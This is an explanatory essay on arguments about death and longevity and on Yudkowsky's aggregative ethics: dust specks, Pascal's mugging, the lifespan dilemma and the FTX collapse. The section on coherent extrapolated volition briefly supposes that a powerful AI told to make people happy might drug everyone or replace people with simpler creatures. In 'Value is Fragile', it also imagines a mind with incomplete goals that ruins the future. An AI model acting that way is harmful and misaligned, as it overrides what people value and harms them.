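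In *Cryonics Chances*, Hanson later considered whether using chemicals to fix the brain's proteins in place might improve the odds. People could then store the brain at close to room temperature without depending on an organisation that might fail. The body would be harder to restart, but Hanson was fairly sure that emulation would be the first workable way to revive anyone.

Signing up for cryonics is therefore a poor test of whether someone thinks death is bad. Kaufman could consider his death a disaster and still refuse to pay for a 1-in-1,500 chance of escaping it. Yudkowsky wrote that when he spoke to his relatives about cryonics they "chose to commit suicide", but people who decline cryonics because they expect it to fail are not choosing to die.

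### Boredom

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would eventually become tedious. *Immortalism* summarises his example of Elina Makropulos, a fictional woman who has lived for 342 years and no longer cares about anything. Williams thought that certain desires, such as the desire to finish a book or raise a child, give us a reason to go on living, and that a person given enough time would satisfy or abandon all of them.

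*Immortalism* replies that human psychology isn't fixed and that people may find new things to care about. Williams had foreseen this kind of answer. If a woman's character changes so much that she has entirely new desires, she may wonder whether the person enjoying life in a thousand years will be her. But people already change a great deal between 20 and 80, and few think they died along the way.

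Williams's argument counts only against the claim that death is a harm at every age. He accepted that death is an evil for anyone who still has desires that give them a reason to keep living, and many 90-year-olds do. Even if he is right about very long lives, anti-deathists oppose only involuntary death, and Elina Makropulos, his example of someone who has lived too long, could choose to die.

*The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* (2024) objects more cautiously that becoming ageless might change a person so deeply that nobody can know beforehand what it would be like, so people who feel sure they would flourish are overconfident. This is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't favour ageing, because death is irreversible and a person who stops ageing and dislikes it can still die later.

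### Finitude and meaning

Kass thought that people live more seriously because their time is short. Bostrom gave the king's advisor phrases taken mostly from Kass and writers like him, including "The finitude of human life is a blessing for every individual". Kass also chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, which wrote in 2003 that people's dedication to their activities depends partly on feeling that they are using themselves up.

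De Grey complained that the council members raised worries of this sort without resolving them. They wrote that a life without this sense would not necessarily be worse, only quite different, and then moved to another topic. He agreed with Kass that a gut feeling of repugnance is evidence about what is right, but it was ageing that he found repugnant.

People would still die if ageing were cured. Someone who never aged but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in an accident each year would live about a thousand years on average, and might die tomorrow. Kass's defenders therefore have to show that people need a limit close to the present one. If a shorter life is more serious, it is hard to see why 80 years should be better than 60.

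If Kass is right that a finite life benefits every individual, a natural death may not harm an old person overall, and curing ageing is not urgent. His view does not suggest that Yehuda's death was harmless.

### Overpopulation and fewer children

If people stop dying but keep having children, the population will grow. Bostrom suggested that they might have children later and less often, use resources more efficiently, or settle in space. Having fewer children would be enough to cap the population. Suppose two billion young people stop ageing and each couple has one child. The next generation will number one billion, the one after that half a billion, and so on, so the total never reaches four billion. If each couple has two children, every generation adds another two billion people, and the total grows without limit.

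Kaufman agreed that death is bad, both for the people left behind and because the person who dies misses future joy. But he argued that if the Earth can support only so many people, ending death won't increase the number alive at any time. He concluded that defeating death matters only to the extent that a year of a long life is better than a year of a short one. A long life might be better because people would not have to see their friends and family die, and would have time to master subjects and build up old friendships. He worried that it could also be worse, because there would be far fewer children, much less of human experience would consist of early learning, and people might be unable to move on from what they first learned.

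The total utilitarian's view of replacement challenges the claim that ending ageing is urgent, but it doesn't deny that death harms the person who dies. If the planet holds eight billion people and long lives make each year 2% better, ending death is worth an extra 160 million good years of life annually. That is a large gain, but the loss from a disaster that killed everyone would be fifty times as large every year.

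Kaufman quoted de Grey, who took the opposite view when asked about human extinction. De Grey said he had never been convinced that losing everyone at once is much worse than losing 150,000 people a day. The only difference he could see was that more people would live in the long run if humanity survived, "but so what?" Kaufman answered that this difference is what makes extinction so terrible. They disagreed about whether people who don't yet exist count, not about how bad it is to die.

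### Would the old hold everyone back?

Cato Unbound published several replies to de Grey's essay. The political scientist Diana Schaub feared that a nation of ageless people would become set in its ways, and pointed out that some countries can only wait for their tyrants to die. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan thought the young would find it hard to rise if the old never made way for them. Elon Musk has similarly argued that old people rarely change their minds, so society needs them to die in order to progress.

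In 2025 the blogger nostalgebraist made a more personal charge, tracing fears of AI catastrophe to anti-deathist transhumanism. Every earlier generation had died and left the world to its successors, while anti-deathists wanted to keep control of it, to "strangle posterity" and "freeze time in place". In *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible* (2025), the writer gave four answers:

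- Many people in the past did not expect to die in the sense nostalgebraist meant, because they believed in an afterlife.
- Authors from past centuries still seem familiar to us, so our human descendants need not be as alien as AIs.
- People change their minds during their lives, as many have about gay marriage.
- Children are human beings, and leaving the world to them is quite different from letting AIs replace everyone.

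The appeal to the afterlife is beside the point, since people who expected to go to heaven still left the Earth to their children. The evidence that living people change their minds is much better. The writer added that treatments for ageing would probably also treat the loss of flexibility in old brains. A commenter argued that people with more time ahead of them have more to gain from trying new things, so longer lives might make them more open-minded. Another replied that companies become slow and conservative as they age, even without biological ageing. None of this shows that opinions would change as quickly as they do now. It also doesn't address the shortage of children, since an ageless generation on a full planet would have very few successors.

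Some LessWrong members tried to construct the best defence of ageing they could, which they called "senexism". Its defender argued that death benefits a society by giving it an evolutionary advantage, much as sexual reproduction does. Others asked what could benefit a society without benefiting any of its members. The defender's side replied that we don't usually describe what is good for a person in terms of her cells. One critic accepted that society could have its own goals but saw no reason to care about them.

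Schaub, Callahan and the senexists may be right that long lives would cause serious social problems. These problems are a reason not to end ageing quickly, but they don't refute the claim that death harms the person who dies, because an event can greatly harm one person while helping everyone else. If nobody aged, few people would propose killing everyone at 80 so that public opinion could keep changing. Societies have gentler ways to replace their leaders, such as term limits and compulsory retirement.

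### Is acceptance self-deception?

In June 2026 a LessWrong writer attacked the common anti-deathist view that most people accept death because they have told themselves comforting stories, citing Yudkowsky's lament for his brother and Bostrom's fable as examples of that view. If people had invented the afterlife to avoid facing death, we would expect the earliest stories about it to be comforting, but many are bleak. In Homer the dead are feeble shades, and Achilles would rather be a poor man's labourer on Earth than rule over them. The Mesopotamians expected the same grim fate for good and bad people. The writer dated most promises of a better afterlife to around the middle of the first millennium BC, although in Egypt the idea that the dead face moral judgement is several centuries older. Many Romans expected no afterlife, and put an epitaph on their graves meaning "I was not, I was, I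 am not, I care not".

The writer also argued that beliefs about the afterlife have little effect on what people do, so disproving them won't win many recruits for the fight against death. As evidence, the writer noted that Christians don't kill innocent children to send them to heaven. This is weaker evidence than the writer thought, because Christians also believe that God forbids murder. The history is more persuasive, since people have lived with death for thousands of years without expecting anything pleasant to follow.

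The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished fearing death from loving life, and found that his own wish to avoid death in the long term came mostly from fear. He was less moved by arguments about the benefits of a longer life, because he found it hard to imagine what a career or a friendship would be like over thousands of years. He guessed that most people in Western societies have suppressed the same fear, and that their hostility to cryonics and longevity research is a defence against it.

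That would support de Grey, but Ngo warned against assuming that other people are like him. Some seem to have lost their fear altogether through meditation, drugs or philosophical arguments about personal identity. He could not tell whether they had corrected a mistake or had come to value different things. Several readers told him they had never felt this fear, or that it had faded as they got older. One said he would prefer not to die, but regarded his death in a few decades as just a fact about the world.

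## Adding up harms and gambles in the LessWrong essays, 2004 to 2022

Someone who thinks every death is bad still has to decide what to do when she can't prevent them all, or when she can save more people only by taking a risk. Yudkowsky wrote about such choices mainly between 2007 and 2009, in essays for Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. He thought harms to different people add up, and that people should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability even when the answer feels wrong. This is close to utilitarianism, but he denied that happiness is the only good, and he did not trust people to break moral rules in order to do more good overall.

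### Torture and dust specks

In "Torture vs. Dust Specks", posted on Overcoming Bias in October 2007, Yudkowsky asked readers to choose between two harms. Either one person is tortured for fifty years, or 3^^^3 people each get a dust speck in the eye that irritates them for a fraction of a second before they blink it away. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, all 3s, with 7,625,597,484,987 layers. That layer count is 3^(3^3), or 3^27.

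Yudkowsky wrote that he thought the answer was obvious, but didn't say what it was. Most readers who replied chose the specks. Hanson said that torture was obviously the right choice, all else being equal, and Yudkowsky then agreed. He attributed the choice of specks to scope insensitivity, people's tendency to react in much the same way to a large number and an inconceivably larger one.

The LessWrong post *How bad is the torture option?* tries to estimate how many specks would be as bad as fifty years of torture. It assumes that a person has ten perceptions a second and counts just over 1.5 billion of them in fifty years, but that is the number of seconds, so the count should be nearly 16 billion. It also assumes that people can distinguish twenty degrees of discomfort, each twice as bad as the last, and concludes that a moment of torture is 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, times as bad as a speck.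 With no discomfort as the lowest degree and a speck as the next, the scale gives 2¹⁸, half as much. On the post's figures, the torture is as bad as roughly 800 trillion specks, and correcting both errors raises this to about four quadrillion. If harms add up in this way, far fewer than 3^^^3 specks would outweigh the torture.

One reader objected that people do not judge torture by counting perceptions. He would rather have a false memory of being tortured for five minutes than one of being tortured for a year, even though both might take him the same time to recall.

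Yudkowsky's main argument, from his January 2008 essay "Circular Altruism", avoids such estimates. It starts with a choice between one person being tortured for fifty years and a googol people (10¹⁰⁰) each being tortured for one second less. Almost everyone would choose to have the one person tortured. The next choice is between those googol people and a googol times as many who each suffer for another second less, and harming the smaller group again seems better. Repeating this step reduces the suffering until the choice is between people who get two specks each and a vastly larger number who get one.

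Removing one second at a time takes about 1.6 billion steps, and the number of people in the last group has about 158 billion digits. That number is still tiny beside 3^^^3, a tower of exponents that passes a trillion digits at its fourth layer. Someone who prefers the smaller group at every step, but prefers the specks to the torture overall, has circular preferences. Yudkowsky compared this to driving from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, which may be fun but leaves you where you started.

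### Ways of resisting the conclusion

Several readers changed the example by arguing that, among so many people, some specks would cause fatal car crashes, killing more people than anyone could count. Yudkowsky had meant to exclude side effects and had avoided examples in which anybody dies. When another reader suggested that the torture victim might kill herself and lose an indefinitely long life, Yudkowsky said this could matter if she would otherwise have been literally immortal. An endless good life contains an infinite number of good years, which no finite number of specks can outweigh.

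Others said a speck is too small to count. Another commenter replied that anyone who rounds a speck down to zero should replace it with a slightly worse harm that she does count and ask the question again. Some readers who preferred the specks said they would pay a penny to prevent all of them, so they evidently thought the specks were at least slightly bad.

The dispute was still going in 2026, when Bentham's Bulldog defended Yudkowsky's answer against the critic Émile Torres, among others, in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026). One reader replied that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are a trillion separate events, which never combine into one great pain. This is true, but the pains of two torture victims never combine either, and it is still worse to torture two people than one. Someone who prefers the specks can say that numbers matter only when comparing harms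 of similar seriousness. But each step of Yudkowsky's chain compares two almost identical harms, so they have to say where in the chain numbers stop mattering.

Some readers put the boundary where pain becomes unbearable. A commenter whom Yudkowsky recommended to people still unconvinced pointed out that any such boundary would be strange. If no amount of pain just below it could be as bad as any pain just above it, then it would be better for a trillion people to suffer the lesser pain for a trillion years than for one person to suffer the barely distinguishable greater pain for a single year. Someone who believes in the boundary might reply that it is blurred. That makes it less abrupt, but somewhere in the blur they must still let a very small difference in pain outweigh an enormous difference in numbers.

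Another way out is to let each additional victim count for less. One reader proposed measuring the badness of an outcome as

10 × T ÷ (T + 1) + S ÷ (S + 1),

where T is the number of people tortured and S the number who get specks. The first torture adds 5 to this total, while any number of specks adds less than 1, so the specks are always better than the torture. He offered the formula only to show that more specks can always be worse without ever becoming as bad as torture. As a guide to action it would be terrible. If four people are already being tortured, a fifth adds only 0.33, but the first speck adds 0.5, so it would be better to spare someone a speck than to spare the fifth person torture. Different numbers would postpone this result, but they couldn't avoid it. Whenever the badness of torture has an upper limit, each further victim must eventually count for almost nothing.

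One reader instead rejected the assumption that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. He said he saw no reason why moral judgements should have this property. But he then can't use his judgements to decide what to do when all the options are available, because each option is worse than some other.

The best objection to choosing torture over dust specks may be that the people who would get the specks would consent to them. In *Revisiting torture vs dust specks*, a LessWrong member with a moral theory based on rights said he would expect all 3^^^3 people to waive their right not to get a speck if it saved somebody from fifty years of torture. Most decent people surely would. But if nobody knew who the victim would be, each person would be choosing between a certain speck and a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of being tortured. An earlier reader observed that blinking to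 keep out a speck raises your chance of being kidnapped by a sadist by more than that, since you can't see him coming. People blink anyway, so they would apparently take the chance of torture. The same people would therefore agree to the torture before learning who the victim is and to the specks afterwards, so an appeal to consent doesn't settle the question unless someone explains which agreement counts.

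### Four hundred lives or five hundred

Yudkowsky opened "Circular Altruism", which he later reworked as *Feeling Moral*, with a choice between saving 400 people for certain and taking a gamble with a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Most people choose to save the 400. Yudkowsky thought this was foolish, because the gamble saves 450 people on average (0.9 × 500).

Yudkowsky then described the same options in terms of deaths. Either 100 people die for certain, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that all 500 do. Now most people choose the gamble. Since only the wording has changed, at least one of these reactions must be a mistake. His slogan for such cases was "shut up and multiply".

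People's answers changed with the wording, but that doesn't show that saving an expected 450 lives is better than saving 400 for certain. Someone could consistently prefer the certain option under both descriptions. Yudkowsky's calculation assumes that each life saved is worth as much as the last, an assumption he stated in passing. One reader pointed out that this assumption would fail if the 500 were the last people on Earth, because losing all of them would also end humanity.

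Other readers said they would gamble if they faced the choice repeatedly, but not if they faced it once. Over a hundred rounds, the gamble saves about 45,000 people, compared with 40,000 for the safe option, and is very unlikely to save fewer. Yudkowsky answered that the same holds when many people face the choice once each, so fewer people survive if everyone treats their own decision as a special case and plays safe.

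Another commenter posed a much harder choice, between saving four people for certain and taking a 0.00000009% chance of saving five billion. The gamble saves 4.5 people on average, so it has the higher expected value by about the same margin as before, although it will almost certainly save no one. The commenter said that Yudkowsky's argument had persuaded him to accept both gambles, and wondered whether Yudkowsky would accept the second.

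### The utilitarian claims he accepted

The philosopher Paul Gowder complained that Yudkowsky kept appealing to utilitarian intuitions without defending them. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that Gowder hadn't said what he meant by utilitarianism, and listed seven claims Gowder might have had in mind.

| Claim | Did Yudkowsky accept it? |
|---|---|
| Good consequences alone determine which actions are right | Unsure about the wording |
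| Actions deserve praise if the person had good reason to expect good consequences | Yes, but people shouldn't worry about deserving praise |
| A 50% chance of something bad should weigh half as much as the certainty of it | Yes |
| Virtuous actions always maximise expected utility under some utility function | No |
| Two harmful events are worse than one | Yes |
| Two separate occurrences of a harm are exactly twice as bad as one | Yes |
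| If A is much worse than B, some tiny chance of A is better than the certainty of B | Yes |

Most of the claims he accepted concern adding and multiplying. His list omits another utilitarian claim, that wellbeing is the only thing that makes an outcome good.

Yudkowsky defended adding up the value of lives by arguing that whether a life here is worth saving doesn't depend on how many people live on the other side of the planet, so each life must add the same amount as the last. He cited experiments as evidence that our feelings are unreliable on this point. People were willing to pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. Others gave much more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight that included her, though the total cost of treatment was the same. Yudkowsky thought this showed that the brain can't multiply by eight, not that a child's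 life is worth less when other children are in danger.

A later objection on LessWrong reversed the slogan. If I care a great deal about one child in front of me and very little about a million far away, I could multiply my concern for the child by a million and conclude that I should care much more about the million. But I could instead divide my small concern for the million by a million and conclude that I should hardly care about the child. Consistency alone doesn't determine which feeling to correct. Yudkowsky would also have to judge that the concern for the one child is nearer the truth, which most people would accept.

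The speck argument depends most on the final claim in the table, which puts torture and specks on a single scale. Yudkowsky defended it with a point from the computer scientist Peter Norvig about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. Their First Law forbids them to harm human beings or let them come to harm, and it takes absolute priority over their other two laws. Norvig observed that a robot that followed it would never act on the others, because every choice has some tiny effect on the risk to humans. In the same way, someone who gave preventing torture absolute priority over relieving minor discomfort could never spend a moment on minor discomfort. People do spend time on small comforts, so they must already be weighing the two against each other.

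At the end of the essay, Yudkowsky calls himself a utilitarian, at least when he is doing something overwhelmingly more important than his own feelings about it. With music, he says, he cares about how people reach a result as well as the result itself.

### More than happiness

The futurist Greg Stock once told Yudkowsky that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he would never take them. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he explained that he valued making a real discovery as well as enjoying it. He saw no value in a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a locked room where nobody sees them, but he also thought the feeling of discovery would lack something if nothing had been discovered. He listed art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship among the things he valued for their own sake.

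A hedonistic utilitarian such as Pearce would disagree, since on his view the pill gives people everything that matters. Yudkowsky could still be another kind of utilitarian, if real discoveries and friendships are part of what makes a person's life go well. He said everything he valued involved people and their experiences somewhere, which fits this reading. But he also cared whether some outside power had manipulated people into the lives they led, even if they never found out.

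This makes adding up harder. Two specks are twice as bad as one because they are the same harm twice, but it is much less clear how many friendships equal a scientific discovery. Yudkowsky thought that judging a single event could be complex, but that one could then simply multiply by the number of people. That works for saving lives, where the same thing is at stake for everybody, but it helps less in choosing between futures that contain different goods.

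In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagined minds that might control the future. One had almost every human value except boredom, and it might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might want the feeling of helping a friend but not care whether the friend exists. A third might make endless discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure such a mind was possible. He thought each future would be nearly worthless, even though only one value was missing. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would do the most damage.

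Total hedonistic utilitarianism ranks the first of these futures very differently. If the repeated experience is the most pleasant one possible, repeating it produces as much happiness as the universe can hold. Yudkowsky's opposition to death therefore can't rest on lost pleasure alone. He wanted people to live long lives because of what they could learn and do, and a mind repeating the same blissful second for a thousand years would learn and do hardly anything.

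He may have exaggerated how easily value is lost. The examples all involve an enormously powerful mind that pursues an incomplete set of goals with nothing to restrain it. A missing value would do less damage if several minds shared control, or if one of them cared a little about what others want. The argument is also awkward because people differ in what they value. If a small omission is enough to ruin the future, a future that perfectly satisfies one person might be nearly worthless to another.

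### Coherent extrapolated volition

By 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a way to avoid choosing between people's values in advance. Under this proposal, a superintelligence would act on what humanity would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we want to be.

Yudkowsky explained extrapolation with an example about two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside it, but it is in box B. If you know this and want to help Fred, you should give him box B, because that is what he would ask for if he knew what you know. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do something similar for all of humanity, correcting for bad reasoning as well as false beliefs.

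People might still disagree after all this correction, and the AI was supposed to act only where their wishes cohered. Yudkowsky wanted it to require wide agreement before bringing something about, but much less agreement before holding back. Suppose 60% of people would want everyone to live in the same kind of society, and the others would hate it. An AI that maximised satisfied preferences might impose that society on everyone, whereas under Yudkowsky's proposal the AI should not act.

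Yudkowsky opposed simply telling an AI to make people happy. He thought this would leave out most of what people value, and a powerful AI would have no reason to preserve whatever its instructions omitted. It might put everyone on a drug, or replace people with simpler creatures that feel more pleasure for the same energy. He also objected that, even if hedonism were true, a few programmers would be permanently deciding a disputed question in moral philosophy for everybody. If an AI built in 1700 had locked in its makers' morals, slavery might never have ended. He wanted people's moral views to be able to improve after the AI was switched on, and he wanted to give rival groups less reason to fight over who built it.

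The proposal therefore isn't utilitarian, although the AI would act as a utilitarian if everyone would become one on learning more. The proposal doesn't guarantee an end to death either. An anti-deathist who supports it is relying on the claim that acceptance of death is mainly rationalisation, which most people would abandon if they knew more and thought more clearly. If that claim is false, a correctly built AI might leave involuntary death in place for those who could not opt out of it.

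Critics have asked whether people's corrected wishes would agree on anything important. The result of extrapolation may also depend on the order in which a person learns things, and if it does, there is no single answer to what she would want. Yudkowsky considered the 2004 text out of date almost as soon as he published it, but he kept using the idea to describe what a superintelligence should eventually aim for.

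### Rules for people who can't trust themselves

Yudkowsky rejected happiness as the only good, and in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (October 2008) he also restricted how people should pursue their aims. He described himself as running on "hostile hardware", because evolution may have shaped people to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. A would-be revolutionary who feels certain that his cause justifies violence probably feels as earlier tyrants did.

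Suppose a hundred people are each 90% sure that a particular fraud would do good. Each fraud would add 100 units of wellbeing if the person is right and destroy 100 if the person is wrong, so each expects a gain of 80. If only thirty of them are right, the hundred frauds together destroy a net 4,000 units. All of them, including the thirty who were right, would do better to follow a rule against fraud, because none of them can tell which group they are in.

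This consequentialist defence of rules goes further than the usual advice to be careful. Yudkowsky said he didn't push people in front of trains to save others or steal from banks to fund altruistic projects. Philosophers sometimes ask people to imagine knowing for certain that killing one person will save five. He replied that some other kind of mind might have such certainty, but that humans never do.

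One reader asked why the limits of human judgement should match the laws and customs of his own society. They probably don't match exactly, since some past laws, such as those requiring people to return escaped slaves, deserved to be broken. Another reader noted that the people who program AIs have the same faults as everybody else, so an AI's calculations may be no more trustworthy than a person's. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for acts like theft and violence, where people have long deceived themselves and the person acting usually gains.

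### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky had described a different problem for expected value in October 2007. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people, a number vastly larger than 3^^^3. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if the chance that he is telling the truth is even 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the expected number of deaths from refusing is unimaginably large, so an expected value calculation favors paying him.

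Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging, after the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of heaven makes it worth believing in God. Larger threats are less likely to be true, but Yudkowsky's difficulty was that their probability doesn't fall fast enough. Under a standard method of assigning probabilities, each additional binary digit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. The stranger needs only a few more digits to add another arrow to his number, but each arrow increases the number of victims far more than it lowers the probability. Yudkowsky said he would rather doubt his understanding of rationality than hand over the money.

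A bounded utility function solves the problem by limiting how bad any outcome can be. If nothing can be worse than the loss of ten billion lives, the expected loss from a threat with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ is far less than one life, whatever number the stranger names. But the limit affects deaths as the reader's formula affected torture, because another billion deaths make almost no difference once an outcome is close to it. The limit also removes Yudkowsky's reason for choosing torture over specks, since the total harm of the specks may then be capped below the harm of the torture.

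Hanson proposed a solution that doesn't change how lives are valued. If a stranger could kill N people depending on what you do with five dollars, you would have power over N people who have no such power. Few people in such a world could be in your position, so before looking at any evidence you should put the chance that you are in it at about 1 in N. The expected number of deaths at stake is then at most N × (1 ÷ N) = 1, further reduced by the chance that the rest of the story is false. Yudkowsky later called this reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

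In 2013 Yudkowsky pointed out a serious difficulty with the penalty. Suppose the stranger tears open the sky to prove his powers. With a penalty of 1 in 3^^^^3, you still couldn't believe him, because the chance that you are hallucinating is incomparably greater. No evidence from human senses would be enough. It seems wrong to be so certain about anything, and Yudkowsky did not claim to have found a fully satisfactory answer. But he denied that his own work on AI was Pascal's mugging, because he thought the chance that AI would kill everyone was large.

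### Trading probability for years of life

The same difficulty arises when the prize is a longer life, as in the "lifespan dilemma" that Yudkowsky described in 2009. You have an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, and otherwise you die within the hour. A trustworthy being offers to make the lifespan inconceivably longer if you let it lower your chance of surviving the hour by one part in a million. If you value every extra year equally, you should accept. The being then makes another offer on the same terms.

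After about 2.3 million trades, your chance of surviving the hour is 8%. After another 2.3 million, it is 0.8%. Each trade looks excellent, but if you keep accepting them you will almost certainly die within the hour, having given up a very good chance of outliving the stars. Yudkowsky had used a similar chain of small steps to defend choosing torture over specks. He admitted that, as a consequentialist, he found it much harder to accept the conclusion that you should keep trading.

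Anti-deathists can refuse these gambles without saying that life eventually stops being good. Suppose that a life of N years has a value of N ÷ (N + 1,000). Every extra year adds something, but the total always stays below 1. The original lifespan is already so close to that limit that no extension could justify giving up a millionth of your chance of survival. But very late years then add almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that death is just as bad at a million as at 30.

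Some philosophers think people should be more willing to accept a small chance of success. In *On expected utility, part 2* (2022), Joe Carlsmith said he would rather save five lives if a coin lands heads than save one for certain. He noted that a small probability is just a series of larger ones, so it would be odd to object to it merely because it is small. Someone who is always willing to halve the chance of success to save five times as many people would, after ten steps, give up saving one person for certain for a 1 in 1,024 chance of saving 9.8 million. This is a good argument against treating small probabilities as zero, but it gives no reason to stop at ten steps.

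### Double or nothing

In March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen publicly asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a bet of this kind. Bankman-Fried had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

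Bankman-Fried accepted on the condition that the second Earth would double the value of the world, and was not somewhere that people would have settled anyway. Cowen objected that Bankman-Fried would end up gambling the world out of existence. Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead gamble it into "an enormously valuable existence".

Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so another round always looks slightly better than stopping.

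| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Number of Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | About 6 in 10³⁰ | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

After ten rounds the expected value is 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that everyone is dead is about 99.88%. Someone who never stops is certain to end up with nothing, even though each decision raised the expected value.

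When the stake is money, there is an easy reason to refuse, because a second billion dollars does most people much less good than the first. The Kelly criterion, a rule for maximizing the long-run growth of a gambler's wealth, recommends staking just 2% of one's money at these odds. Bankman-Fried wrote in 2020 that he would bet more than the rule recommends. He planned to give the money away, and he thought the world's problems were so large that each extra dollar would do nearly as much good as the last. That may be true for a donor giving thousands, but it is doubtful for billions spent on a few small causes, where the best projects soon have all the money they can use.

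The bet with Earths is harder for a total utilitarian to refuse, because a second Earth full of happy people doubles the total. A person-affecting utilitarian can easily refuse it, because the eight billion people already alive would gain nothing from adding another eight billion and would run a 49% risk of dying. Most anti-deathists would presumably refuse for the same reason, since they object to what death does to the person who dies.

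### After FTX failed

FTX collapsed in November 2022, after Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use billions of dollars in customer deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Many rationalists had admired him, and the movement had to ask whether its way of reasoning had encouraged him.

The most common answer was the one Yudkowsky had given in 2008. As FTX was failing, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable, and that consequentialists in particular should commit to honesty in advance. In a 2022 tweet, Yudkowsky advised people to go three-quarters of the way from deontology, the morality of rules and duties, to utilitarianism, and stop there. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical of the reasoning itself. He took Bankman-Fried's answer to Cowen seriously, and thought that someone who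 keeps accepting such bets should expect to lose everything.

It is unclear how much Bankman-Fried's philosophy influenced his actions. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at his trial that he didn't think utilitarians could justify rules against lying and stealing. She also testified that he had said he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails if heads made it more than twice as good. If her account is right, he had considered the kind of rule that Yudkowsky recommended and rejected it. But shortly after the collapse, he told the journalist Kelsey Piper that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. People have also committed similar frauds without any moral theory.

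Yudkowsky's rule is a good answer to the fraud. Bankman-Fried was taking other people's money, stood to gain power from it, and could easily have deceived himself about the benefits. Even someone with no aversion to risk has to count the harm to customers and the loss of trust in every cause Bankman-Fried supported.

But a rule against lying and stealing does not forbid playing Cowen's game, because the player need not deceive or rob anyone. A rule against gambling with human lives would forbid it. Yudkowsky had rejected that rule in the choice between saving 400 lives and gambling to save 500, where he dismissed the objection to gambling as a feeling that should give way to multiplication. A total utilitarian who accepts that gamble but refuses Cowen's has to deny that two Earths are worth twice as much as one, or give up maximising expected value when everything is at stake.

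## How widely the views were held, and what critics make of them, 2009 to 2026

Yudkowsky's readers did not always agree with him. LessWrong members have surveyed one another since 2009, and the results give a rough idea of how many were consequentialists and how many had made plans to escape death. The table covers the first five surveys, starting with Yvain's *survey results* (2009). The shares for ethics and cryonics are of all respondents, including those who skipped the question.

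| Year | Respondents | What the organisers asked about ethics | Consequentialist | Signed up for cryonics | Median chance that someone now alive will reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | Moral theory, with write-in answers | 57% | 1.8% | 20% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | The moral philosophy they most identified with | 62% | 4.3% | 10% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | Moral views, with "other" as an option | 62% | 3.7% | 10% |
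| 2013 | 1,636 | – | – | 4.0% | 10% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | The view they accepted or leaned towards | 60% | 4.3% | 10% |

Yvain put the share of consequentialists in 2009 at 73%, counting only the 128 people who answered the question. Among those who answered, the share fell to 66% in 2011, while among all participants it rose from 57% to 62%. There is no clear trend, but on either count most participants called themselves consequentialists.

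The participants were volunteers and an unusual group. According to the *2011 Survey Results*, 89% were men and the average age was 27. On average, men gave a 24.7% chance that someone then alive would reach the age of 1,000, while women gave 9.2%. The overall average was 23.6%, but it would have been about 17% if half the participants had been women.

The group surveyed also kept changing. Over half the participants in 2012 had not taken the previous survey, and nearly half had never posted on the site. By 2016 the organisers were surveying a wider community around LessWrong, and 2,565 people replied, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*.

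### Consequentialists who were not utilitarians

In 2009 the consequentialists were split about evenly between the ordinary version and Yudkowsky's. Many complained that they didn't know what one or the other version was, and some knew they were consequentialists but not which kind.

The 2012 survey is more informative because the organisers also asked about torture and dust specks. A total utilitarian should choose the torture, since enough tiny harms add up to more than one terrible harm. In total, 735 participants called themselves consequentialists, but only 261 participants chose the torture, while 435 chose the specks. Even if all 261 were consequentialists, another 474 consequentialists did not choose the torture. Up to 240 of those may have skipped the question, so at least 234 answered it without choosing the torture.

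Many participants also seem to have agreed with Yudkowsky that happiness is not the only good. In his story *Three Worlds Collide*, aliens want to remove human suffering by altering human nature. Of the 102 people who gave an opinion on the ending in 2009, two-thirds preferred the version in which humans destroy one of their own colonies to keep the aliens away. One reader saw nothing to dislike in the aliens' offer, which he or she took to be peace and a great deal of fun, and a hedonistic utilitarian would probably agree. These preferences are weaker evidence than the answers about torture, because people may enjoy an ending that they would never choose in real life.

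### What they did about death

The regular question about long life measured how likely respondents thought living to 1,000 was, not whether they thought it would be good. Someone who wanted to live that long could still put the chance at 1%. The wording also changed after 2009, when the question was about drugs that would let the current generation live beyond 1,000. From 2011 it was about whether anyone then alive would reach that age.

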